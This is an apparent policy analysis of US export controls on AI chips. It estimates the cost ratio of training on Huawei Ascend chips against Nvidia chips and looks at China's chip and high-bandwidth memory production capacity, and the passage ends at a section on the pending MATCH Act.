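With k at 2 and a $1 billion job, the laboratory would have kept buying smuggled chips in April unless R was above $280 million. In November it would have switched even if R were zero.

The November figure is the least certain. Hindustan Times warns that many sellers may be middlemen or scammers, and Freedom Bunker puts the US price at $770,000 to $1.2 million. At $1.2 million, the break-even k is 2.4. The break-even k also falls, from 5.35 to 3.13, if servers are only half the cost of a job and the rest goes to power, buildings and staff. With both adjustments it is 1.65, so a laboratory with k at 2 would still prefer smuggled chips.

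Location verification would affect this buyer through the premium. If pings helped investigators catch the resellers who divert chips, fewer chips would reach China and the price would rise. A successful Chip Security Act could therefore cause substitution among Chinese laboratories even though they never pay for the mechanism. But the remote-access rule probably had a larger effect. When a laboratory could rent abroad at ordinary prices, its m was close to zero, so with k at 2 it would have needed an R of $1.1 billion to switch. Now its main alternative to domestic chips is smuggled ones. If a court struck the rule down, the old threshold would apply again.

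Enforcement also makes some of the uncovered alternatives more expensive. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that servers with the five-year-old A100 tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000, as buyers bid for older hardware and repurposed gaming GPUs. So for a laboratory considering older chips, k rises along with m.

### How Chinese companies are responding

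The closest thing to a measurement of how buyers would respond is a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. Two sources said it was considering moving as much as half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, and most of it if it lost access to Nvidia. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts. None of the three has settled on an amount, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the remote-access rule.

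These are budgets, and the same money buys less computing on a less efficient chip. The useful measure is the leakage rate, which is the computing gained on uncovered chips divided by the computing lost on covered ones. If Tencent moved 15 billion yuan to uncovered chips and k was 2, the money would buy half as much computing, so the leakage rate would be 50%. If suppliers could fill only half of its orders, the rate would be 25%.

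Supply may well be the tighter limit. The sources told Reuters that domestic production could not keep pace with demand, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The November rule also made it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign foundries, so it reduced the supply of uncovered chips while increasing demand for them. A laboratory that meets the switching condition might therefore be unable to find chips to buy. Smuggled chips may also run short, since one trader expected the supply to last only two or three months.

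Buyers in that position do less computing. Three of Reuters' sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and Alibaba said it might lower its long-term target for data-centre capacity. The start-up Moonshot AI warned that losing overseas computing could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. In October, before the rule, the think tank Institute for Progress estimated that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027, according to CNA. If China lost all of that, the remaining two-thirds would have to grow by half to make up for it.

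### State orders, subsidies and other limits of the model

Chinese companies' choice of chips depends on government pressure as well as price. Thubron notes that Beijing urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 and has steered them towards Huawei and other domestic suppliers. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described China as aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors. A company that buys Huawei's chips on Beijing's orders would have bought them without the Chip Security Act, so those purchases don't count as substitution. Attributing all of Huawei's growth to American rules would therefore overstate how much substitution the rules cause.

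A subsidy lowers what the buyer pays without making the chips better. If k is 2 and the state pays half, the buyer's cost falls to C. With S at $100 million and t at 1%, the buyer would then switch for an R of only $90 million. But a subsidy does not by itself produce more chips, and when chips are scarce, some of it may go into higher prices.

The condition also treats the choice as all or nothing, whereas Tencent is considering a split. A company can keep its scarce Nvidia chips for training and run finished models on domestic ones, so k would differ between the two jobs. S should also include losses from delay, because a laboratory that spends six months porting its software may lose more from a late release than it pays its engineers.

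Finally, k and S can change as buyers switch. Once one laboratory has made its software work on a domestic chip, others may be able to reuse some of that work, and the chip's designer has more revenue to spend on the next chip. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November that the US rule "sets everyone back in China", but he expected Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run.

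## What it costs to train on Huawei Ascend chips

Huawei sells more AI chips than any other Chinese designer, so its Ascend accelerators are the obvious chips for estimating the cost ratio k in practice. Published figures suggest that a training job costs roughly 1.7 to 3.3 times as much on Ascend chips as on Nvidia chips bought at ordinary US prices. The range is wide because Huawei publishes few prices and much of the extra cost depends on software.

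Most of the evidence comes from the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. Its successor, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions. The 950PR, on sale since March 2026, has slower memory and is meant mainly for the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt. The 950DT has faster memory and is the version for training. Huawei claimed in September that large 950 systems were already in wide commercial use, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. But ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first cluster built on the 950DT started up in mid-November, so few developers can have trained a large model on it yet.

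### Arithmetic speed and memory

Developers have mostly trained models with 16-bit numbers, but increasingly do part of the work with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process but less precise. Four-bit numbers are more common in inference than in training. The table compares the two Ascend chips with Nvidia's Blackwell generation, using the GB200 or the B300 depending on the row. The 950DT's speeds are for its fastest version and come from Lockwood's *Ascend 910*. The GB200's 16-bit speed comes from SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*.

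| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | about 780 | 547 | 2,500 (GB200) |
| 8-bit floating-point speed | no native support | 1,034 | about 5,000 (GB200) |
| 4-bit floating-point speed | no native support | 2,007 | 13,500 (B300) |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | about 190 GB (GB200) |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
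| Link speed to other chips, each way | 0.4 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |

Huawei's newer Ascend chip, the 950DT, is slower than the older 910C when working with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI explains that this is because Huawei shrank the two pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each, probably because smaller pieces are easier to make without defects. The 950DT is faster only when a developer can use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

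Epoch AI's main comparison puts the B300 at nearly seven times the speed of the Ascend 950, but it uses 4-bit numbers and so overstates the gap for most training today. At 16 bits, one GB200 is as fast as 3.2 910Cs or 4.6 950DTs. The 4-bit comparison may become more relevant, however. Nvidia's next chip, the VR200 of the Rubin generation, can perform 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second in training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*. That is 17.5 times as fast as the 950 and almost nine times as fast as the Ascend 960DT, which Huawei has brought forward to early 2027.

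Memory is a smaller handicap. A common rule of thumb is that training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, to hold the weight itself and the running totals used to adjust it. A model with 1.6 trillion weights needs 25.6 TB, which would fill the memory of 200 910Cs, 178 950DTs or about 135 GB200s. A frontier run uses far more chips than that. Blackwell has only twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth but a larger lead in arithmetic speed, so the Ascend chip has more bandwidth per calculation. Older Ascend cards were worse off. *MindVL*, a 2025 paper on training models that handle images and text, warns that their 64 GB of memory risked interrupting the training of very large models, and also lists slow card-to-card links among their shortcomings.

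### Links between chips and whole systems

Huawei compensates for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 910C chips across 16 racks with optical cables, whereas Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 chips in one rack with copper. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts the Huawei system at about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the Nvidia rack at 180,000 trillion, so CloudMatrix is about 1.7 times as fast with 5.3 times as many chips. It also has 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

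Each GPU in the Nvidia rack can send data to the others at 900 GB a second, but the rate falls to 100 GB a second between racks. Huawei's CloudMatrix sustains about 400 GB a second across all 384 chips, so its links may be an advantage for a job that needs a little more than one Nvidia rack.

The advantage is harder to assess in Huawei's newer system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which should connect up to 8,192 950DTs. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods form the full system. Each chip can send 1 TB a second into the network, but a message to a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Epoch AI points out that Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how much of that speed is maintained between distant chips. The working system that Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 accelerator cards, an eighth of the maximum.

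Huawei's own comparison with Nvidia also shows how much it relies on using more chips. Converge Digest reports Huawei's claim that the SuperPoD has 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's planned NVL144. The NVL144 has 72 chips, and the 144 in its name comes from Nvidia's practice at the time of counting each half of a chip separately. The SuperPoD has 114 times as many chips, so by Huawei's figures each Nvidia chip has the computing power of 17 Ascend chips.

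### Power

CloudMatrix uses about four times as much power as the Nvidia rack, or 2.3 times as much per unit of arithmetic. The 950 does not seem to have narrowed this gap. Huawei's Atlas 350 card, which contains a cut-down 950PR, performs 425 trillion 16-bit operations a second at just under 600 watts, or about 0.7 trillion per watt. Nvidia designed its B100, an early Blackwell chip, for 1,750 trillion at 700 watts, or 2.5 trillion per watt, which is about 3.5 times as many. The gap may be smaller for the faster Blackwell chips, which draw more power.

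The Huawei 910C's lower energy efficiency matters more when electricity is expensive or the buyer can't get enough of it. A data centre with a fixed power supply would do less than half as much 16-bit work on 910Cs as on GB200s, even if the 910Cs were free.

### Failures during long runs

Because the chips in a training run depend on each other's results, one failure can stop the whole job. The operators then restart it from the last saved copy of the weights and repeat the work done since. If N chips each fail once every M hours on average, the cluster has a failure about every M ÷ N hours, so larger clusters have failures more often.

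Suppose that chips of both brands run for an average of five years, or 43,800 hours, before failing, and that each failure wastes one hour of the whole cluster's time. A cluster of 1,000 GB200s would fail every 44 hours and lose 2.3% of its time. A cluster of 910Cs would need 3,200 chips to match its peak speed, so it would fail every 14 hours and lose 7.3%. The extra lost time would raise the cost of the job by about 5%.

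The penalty could be much larger if Ascend chips or their optical parts fail more often than Nvidia's. Epoch AI notes that systems with thousands of linked chips need more switches and optical modules than a 72-chip rack, and that they fail more often. Huawei seems to be working on this. Its next system, the Atlas 960E, replaces 48,000 separate optical modules with 5,500 units mounted close to the chips, which should leave fewer parts to break. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) listed unreliability and downtime among the problems with Nvidia's own GB200.

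### Software and utilisation

No chip reaches its peak speed throughout a training run. The standard measure of how close it gets is model FLOPs utilisation, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as

utilisation = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ peak operations per second.

A token is a word or part of a word. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight the model uses, plus some extra for long texts. The same guide suggests aiming to use more than 40% of the chips' computing capacity. Much of the rest is lost while chips wait for data from other chips. Slower chips must be used in larger numbers to do the same work, so they usually spend more time waiting.

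The best-known utilization figure for Ascend is Huawei's own. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by the company's Pangu team, reports 30.0% on about 6,000 chips. The model has 718 billion weights but uses only some of them for each token, a design called mixture of experts. Such models are harder to run efficiently on any brand of chip, so comparing this 30% with the general target of 40% may be somewhat unfair to Huawei. But the Pangu team chose the model's dimensions to suit Ascend chips and could call on Huawei's engineers, so an outside laboratory might do worse.

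Utilisation on the older 910B varies widely with the model being trained. *TurboGR* (2026) tested recommendation models and measured 39% and 25% on two of the larger ones, but only 0.4% on a tiny one. Even the larger models had at most about 200 million weights, so these results show what the chip can do under favourable conditions but are weak evidence of how it would perform in a frontier training run.

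Some of the shortfall comes from CANN, the software through which programs use Ascend chips. Most training tools assume that a developer has CUDA, Nvidia's equivalent. According to *MindVL*, a simple adaptation of these tools to Ascend is expensive and makes them slower, so its team wrote a separate training framework. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA.

Software can improve quickly, though. On Nvidia's H100, utilisation in a standard training test rose from 34% to 54% during 2024 with no change to the hardware, according to SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025). Huawei has made the 950 easier to program by adding hardware support for the style of parallel computing that CUDA uses. In September 2026 DeepSeek released software it had developed with Huawei on a system of 128 Ascend 950s. The project, TileLang, supports Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Huawei hardware,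 according to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026). A laboratory that writes its code in TileLang should have a lower porting cost, S.

### What developers have trained on Ascend

Reports about training on Ascend often confuse pre-training with post-training. Pre-training builds a model from random weights and takes most of the computing. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, adjusts the pre-trained model, for example to follow instructions. Chips that can handle post-training reliably for a few days may still fail in a pre-training run that lasts for months.

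| Model | Job on Ascend | Chips | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion weights (2025) | All stages of training | About 6,000 Ascends | Huawei |
| DeepSeek R2 (2025) | Attempted training, abandoned | Ascends | Epoch AI |
| GLM-Image (January 2026) | All stages of training | Ascends in Atlas 800T A2 servers | Its developer, Zhipu |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion weights (June 2026) | Post-training by a Huawei-led team | About 1,000 910Cs | Shenzhen government |
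| Xing4, 285 billion weights (November 2026) | Pre-training | 8,192 910Cs | Its developer, China Telecom |
| DeepSeek V5 (planned for 2027) | Pre-training | Ascend 950s | Unnamed industry sources |

DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 on Ascend chips is the most informative case, because the company had strong reasons to want it to work. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

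A few months later, Zhipu announced that it had trained GLM-Image entirely on Huawei chips and Huawei's MindSpore software, according to ZDNet Korea's *엔비디아 없어도 된다"…中 지푸AI, 화웨이 칩만으로 '두뇌' 만들었다*. GLM-Image generates pictures, so the announcement does not show that Zhipu could train its large language models the same way. In June, Shen (2026) listed five models trained on Chinese chips in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, including one from the delivery company Meituan, and said that a growing number of laboratories were experimenting with domestic chips for the earlier stages of training.

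The work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was post-training, though it adjusted all of the model's weights. The claim reached the press through the government of Shenzhen, Huawei's home city (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). A technical paper on a similar project, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), followed in July. Reporting the news at the time, Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, nonetheless judged that Chinese chipmakers were struggling with training but succeeding with inference.

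Xing4 is better evidence that someone other than Huawei can pre-train a large language model on these chips. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion of its 285 billion weights for each token. Training on each token therefore takes about 6 × 17 billion = 102 billion operations, ignoring the extra for long texts. The 8,192 chips have a combined peak of 6.4 million trillion operations a second. If they ran at Pangu's 30%, they would process about 19 million tokens a second, or 1.6 trillion a day. Around 1,900 GB200s at 40% could match that. China Telecom's engineers designed the model around Ascend, studying how its depth, width and other features affected the chips' speed. A laboratory that switched to Ascend with a model designed for Nvidia would have to repeat some of this work, which adds to the cost of switching.

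DeepSeek may now try again to train on Ascend chips, which it had been using mainly for inference. It reportedly plans to pre-train its V5 model on them. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V5预训练计划采用华为昇腾芯片* (2026) attributes the report to the *STAR Market Daily*, which cited several people in the supply chain. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, identifies the chip as the 950. A completed V5 would be stronger evidence than anything in the table, but so far it is only a reported plan. Huawei expects many Chinese developers to start training on the 950DT in 2027.

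Ascend chips are much more competitive at serving users than at training. When a model generates text, its speed depends largely on memory bandwidth, and Epoch AI estimates that the 950DT and the B300 offer the same bandwidth per dollar. That would put the hardware part of k close to 1, before allowing for power and software. Huawei researchers have claimed in a paper that CloudMatrix outperforms Nvidia processors at running DeepSeek's R1 model, but they had an interest in saying so. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* quotes a Huawei scientist who said the paper's purpose was to build confidence in Chinese chips. MegaObzor's *У Huawei заказали 160 тысяч ускорителей Ascend 950DT*, a weak source, reports that DeepSeek has ordered 160,000 950DTs, all for inference.

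### An estimate of k

The penalties can be combined in one formula:

k = (h × p + (1 − h) × e) × u × f

- h is the share of an Nvidia job's cost that goes on hardware. The estimate assumes 80%, and treats the other 20% as costs that rise with power use, such as electricity, cooling and buildings.
- p is the price of Ascend hardware per unit of peak speed, divided by Nvidia's.
- e is the same ratio for power.
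- u is Nvidia's utilisation divided by Ascend's. With 40% and 30%, it is 1.33.
- f is the penalty for extra failures, taken as 1.05.

Lockwood gives a price of $8.2 million for CloudMatrix, or about $27,300 per thousand trillion 16-bit operations a second of peak speed. An eight-chip B300 server costs about $550,000 in the United States. If each B300 chip matches the B200's 16-bit speed of 2,250 trillion operations a second, Nvidia's price for the same peak speed is about $30,600. So p is 0.9, meaning Huawei's hardware is slightly cheaper per unit of peak speed. With e at 2.3, the bracket comes to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 2.3 = 1.18. Multiplying by 1.33 and 1.05 gives a k of 1.7.

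That assumes that both laboratories train with 16-bit numbers, but the one with Nvidia chips could use 8-bit numbers, for which the 910C has no native floating-point support. In SemiAnalysis's H100 tests, switching to 8-bit numbers doubled the peak speed but cut utilisation from 54% to 39.5%, so training ran about 1.46 times as fast (2 × 39.5 ÷ 54). This raises k from 1.7 to 2.4.

Epoch AI assumes the 950DT costs $20,000, compared with roughly $40,000 for a B300. At 16-bit precision, these prices give a p of about 2.1. The 3.5 from the Atlas 350 comparison can serve as an estimate of e, since both 950 versions use the same silicon for arithmetic.

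| | 910C, both at 16 bits | 910C at 16 bits, Nvidia at 8 | 950DT, both at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price ratio, p | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Power ratio, e | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Weighted cost of peak speed | 1.18 | 1.18 | 2.38 |
| Utilisation ratio, u | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Failure penalty, f | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Nvidia's gain from 8-bit numbers | 1 | 1.46 | 1 |
| **k** | **1.7** | **2.4** | **3.3** |

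Huawei's newer chip probably doesn't cost more to train on than its older one. The last column compares the prices of bare chips, and the rest of the server makes up a large part of Nvidia's price. If a complete 950DT system cost as much per chip as CloudMatrix does, about $21,400, p would be 1.3 and k would again be 2.4. A k of 2.4 is probably the best single estimate for either chip, though the two results match partly by luck.

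Rental costs offer a rough check on k. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a GB200 to a large cloud company at $1.86 an hour in July 2026. A GB200 at 40% utilisation does about 4.3 times as much work as a 910C at 30%, so the 910C would have to cost 44 cents an hour for k to be 1. CloudMatrix's price, spread over five years of constant use, comes to 49 cents per chip an hour before electricity, buildings or interest. So k is above 1 unless Huawei cuts its price or raises utilisation.

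Software could change the result substantially. The first column would fall to 1.2 if Ascend matched Nvidia's utilisation, and rise to 3.3 if an inexperienced team managed only 15%. A run that never finishes, like DeepSeek's in 2025, has no useful cost ratio, because the laboratory pays for the chips and gets no model.

Prices are nearly as uncertain. CloudMatrix's price dates from its 2025 launch, and Huawei admits it cannot meet demand, so buyers may now pay more. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, citing BigGo Finance, gives the only reported price for a 950, which is 111,000 yuan (about $16,000) for the 950PR. Nvidia's prices could change too. If Rubin chips cost less per unit of work than Blackwell chips, k will rise even if Huawei's costs stay the same.

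At a k of 2.4, the lawful buyer in the earlier $1 billion example would switch to Ascend only if it expected to lose about $1.5 billion from being watched or cut off. But Ascend could be cheaper for a Chinese laboratory facing late November's smuggling prices.

Customers outside China can now rent the chips instead of importing them. Huawei Cloud has rented Ascend 950 clusters to overseas customers since 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). The cluster that ServerNews describes, a 1 billion yuan ($150 million) project in a southern Chinese city, is also for foreign clients. Customers who rent don't have to buy or maintain the chips, but they still have to port their software, and using a service in China would expose their data to a different government. Huawei has said it will not expand fully into foreign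 markets while demand at home is so high.

### Cambricon and other Chinese designers

Cambricon, a Beijing company, planned to more than triple its output of AI chips during 2026, according to ZDNet Korea. Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also increasing production of their own accelerators. Moore Threads, which designs GPUs, has announced a 100,000-GPU cluster with the cloud business of the retailer JD, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows*. There is little in these announcements about what training on the chips would cost, and Huawei's k may not apply to them. A laboratory that has ported its software to Ascend would have to port much of it again for each of these brands, unless it uses a tool that supports several. The brands compete with Huawei for the same scarce Chinese memory, so a laboratory that cannot get enough Ascends may not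 find it easier to buy from Cambricon.

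## How many AI chips China can make

Even a Chinese laboratory willing to pay more for Ascend chips may be unable to get them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are so much faster that Huawei's output amounts to less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its foundry, SMIC, also wastes a lot of silicon, but for now it probably has wafers to spare.

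### Wafers and yield

A foundry prints many copies of a circuit onto a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across, and cuts it into pieces called dies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed for the finest printing, and the Netherlands has barred it from selling them to China since 2019. The Chinese foundry SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints its finest layers in several passes, which is slower, costs more and leaves more room for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its Rubin chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made this way. The teardown found that SMIC had improved its density but was still well behind on energy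 efficiency.

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Industry insiders put SMIC's at about 40% for advanced chips, against a usual 80%, according to a December 2026 article in Hindustan Times. If defects fall at random, the chance that a die has none is

yield = e^(−A × D),

where A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. The Ascend 950 has two arithmetic dies of about 4 square centimetres each, so a 40% yield implies a D of about 0.23. At the same D, the larger dies of the older 910C would have a yield of only 22%.

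| | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies | Two-die chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 at SMIC's reported yield | 143 | 40% | 57 | 28 |
| Ascend 950 at the usual yield | 143 | 80% | 114 | 57 |
| Ascend 910C at SMIC's defect rate | 80 | 22% | 17 | 8 |

By shrinking the dies, Huawei got more than three times as many chips from each wafer, which helps explain why it accepted a chip that is slower at 16-bit arithmetic. The 40% yield is an informal figure given without a die size, but it is plausible for the 950. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres, and the same formula gives 35% for a die the size of the 950's.

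Epoch AI expects about 1.07 million of this year's Ascends to be 950s. At a 40% yield, and if a fifth of the chips fail during packaging, SMIC needs about 3,900 wafers a month to make them. It needs about 5,100 more if it also has to make the dies for the remaining 910Cs. SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Even with the yield and packaging losses, making both chips would take only about 9,000 wafers a month, or 15% of the 2026 capacity.

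Other chips compete for the rest of SMIC's capacity. Huawei's phone processors use the same family of processes, and Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that meeting Cambricon's target would require SMIC to rebalance its commitments to several important customers. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe capacity shortage across the industry in 2027, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*. Huawei is building its own factories.

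Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware reports that JP Morgan estimates an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of a wafer to the finished processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. If Chinese buyers rushed to order in December 2026, chips from wafers started that month would be ready around August 2027.

### Memory and packaging

Much of Huawei's past output depended on foreign parts. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC by getting around export controls. Chinese companies also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US restrictions took effect. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so that was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stacks during 2026.

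The main Chinese replacement is CXMT, the country's largest memory manufacturer. SemiAnalysis expects it to start 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets three-quarters of the resulting memory in 2026, plus everything from a much smaller producer, XMC. That would be enough for only 240,000 of Huawei's 950DT training chips, if each had 96 GB of memory instead of 144 GB.

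Huawei avoids the shortage in the 950PR by using slower memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. The rest of the foreign stockpile goes into 910Cs because it does not fit the 950DT. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 therefore has four parts. The last column converts each into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. A 950 counts as about 0.5 H100s and a 910C as about 0.8.

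| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **All Ascends** | | **1.5 million** | **880,000** |
| **Nvidia** | | **5.9 million** | **23 million** |

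Only about 14% of Huawei's computing power comes from chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The weakest part of the estimate is the smuggling figures, which Epoch AI inferred from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls highly speculative.

The last step is packaging, in which a factory mounts the dies and memory side by side and wires them together. If a package fails, the good memory inside it is wasted too. For one batch of older chips, Epoch AI assumed that 80% of packages worked. Raising that share to 90% would give Huawei an eighth more chips from the same memory. Doubling SMIC's yield would make each chip cheaper, but it would add few chips while memory is this scarce.

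Tencent's plans show how quickly demand could exceed supply. Half of its planned Nvidia budget for 2027, about $2.25 billion, would buy some 33,000 B300s at US server prices, or about 74,000 H100 equivalents. Matching that would take nearly 150,000 Huawei 950DTs, almost half of what Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

### Why the counts disagree

Market researchers count chips instead of computing power, and they don't all count the same chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* cites via Reuters. The *Wall Street Journal* has reported that Huawei itself expects to ship 1.5 million for the year, which would require about 930,000 in the second half. This is possible, since its 950DT chip was not due until late in the year.

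IDC also counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators, or 34% of the Chinese market, which implies a total of about 2 million accelerators in six months. That count is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement in August that its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). IDC may be counting chips that reached China through other companies, or sales from earlier in the year.

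TrendForce, another research firm, forecasts that 5 million high-end AI chips will ship in China in 2026. For both firms to be right, shipments would have to rise from 2 million in the first half to 3 million in the second, so TrendForce is probably using a broader definition. Its total may also include imports. Some reports count dies instead of finished chips, and because each recent Ascend chip contains two compute dies, confusing the two doubles the estimate of output.

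Epoch AI's estimate covers only Huawei, which the company credits with about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese designers produce. On that basis, all Chinese designers together would produce about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in 2026, or 5% of Nvidia's output. IDC's figures suggest that designers other than Huawei have a larger share, since about 1.3 million of the accelerators IDC counted came from companies other than Nvidia. If these were all Chinese and as fast as Huawei's, the national total would be about 2 million H100 equivalents, or 9% of Nvidia's output. That total is likely too high, because many of the chips are probably slower and some may be American.

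All these figures are for peak speed, so they overstate how much useful work Chinese chips do compared with Nvidia's.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Huawei's output might fall in 2027 once the foreign memory is gone. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 55,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Using those figures, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028 from Chinese HBM alone. That is slightly more than Huawei will make in 2026 with memory from all sources, and about 1% of the nearly 100 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

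The 1% figure excludes smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory, so it is better treated as a low estimate. The 950PR, which uses slower memory, accounts for more than 40% of Huawei's computing output this year. Huawei's published plans do not include more chips of that kind, but the company could change those plans. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provided, its output would rise to about 11% of Nvidia's. Smuggling that much would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

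By 2028, memory supply will account for less of Huawei's disadvantage. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's Chinese supply that year, down from 73 times in 2026. Over the same period, the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte grows from 2.7 to 9 times what Huawei gets. A faster Huawei chip, such as the planned Ascend 960DT, would help narrow the gap in computing power per gigabyte but would not increase the supply of memory.

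Running finished models depends more on memory bandwidth than training does, and Huawei is less far behind Nvidia on bandwidth. In 2028, Huawei's chips made with Chinese HBM would supply total bandwidth equal to 3.2% of Nvidia's. Chinese chips could therefore replace somewhat more of the computing used to run models than of the computing used to train them.

Chinese sources are more optimistic. Xiang Ligang, who heads an industry institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the gap with the international frontier was "no longer wide". CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was seven times that of a year earlier, but part of the increase came from higher memory prices. Those prices also give CXMT a reason to keep making ordinary memory instead of HBM.

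### What the MATCH Act would do

Congress is considering whether to restrict China's chipmaking as well as its access to American chips. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would press allies to stop supplying and servicing certain chipmaking machines. Like the Chip Security Act, it was still pending on 3 December 2026.

The House version, US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets out these steps:

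1. Within 90 days, US agencies list the machines and parts that China cannot yet make in volume to a comparable standard, along with the Chinese factories that make advanced chips.
2. The United States asks allies to block sales of those machines to China as a whole, and to require licences for servicing anything in the listed factories. Servicing includes software updates, training and remote advice.
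3. If an ally has not complied after 240 days, Commerce must impose the controls itself. It could claim authority over any foreign machine that contains controlled American content, however little.

Foreign companies could keep supplying the existing factories in China that they own. The law would expire after five years.

The Senate version allows 150 days, plus a possible 90-day extension. If the president signed it at the end of December 2026, the first deadline would be in late May 2027, compared with late August under the House text. The Senate version would also require Commerce to act only if diplomacy had failed and delay would materially harm national security, according to Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026). It covers every immersion DUV system, the type that SMIC needs for advanced chips, and names factories linked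 to SMIC, Huawei and the large memory makers, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* by Amuse on X.

### Whether it would cap output or build up Chinese toolmakers

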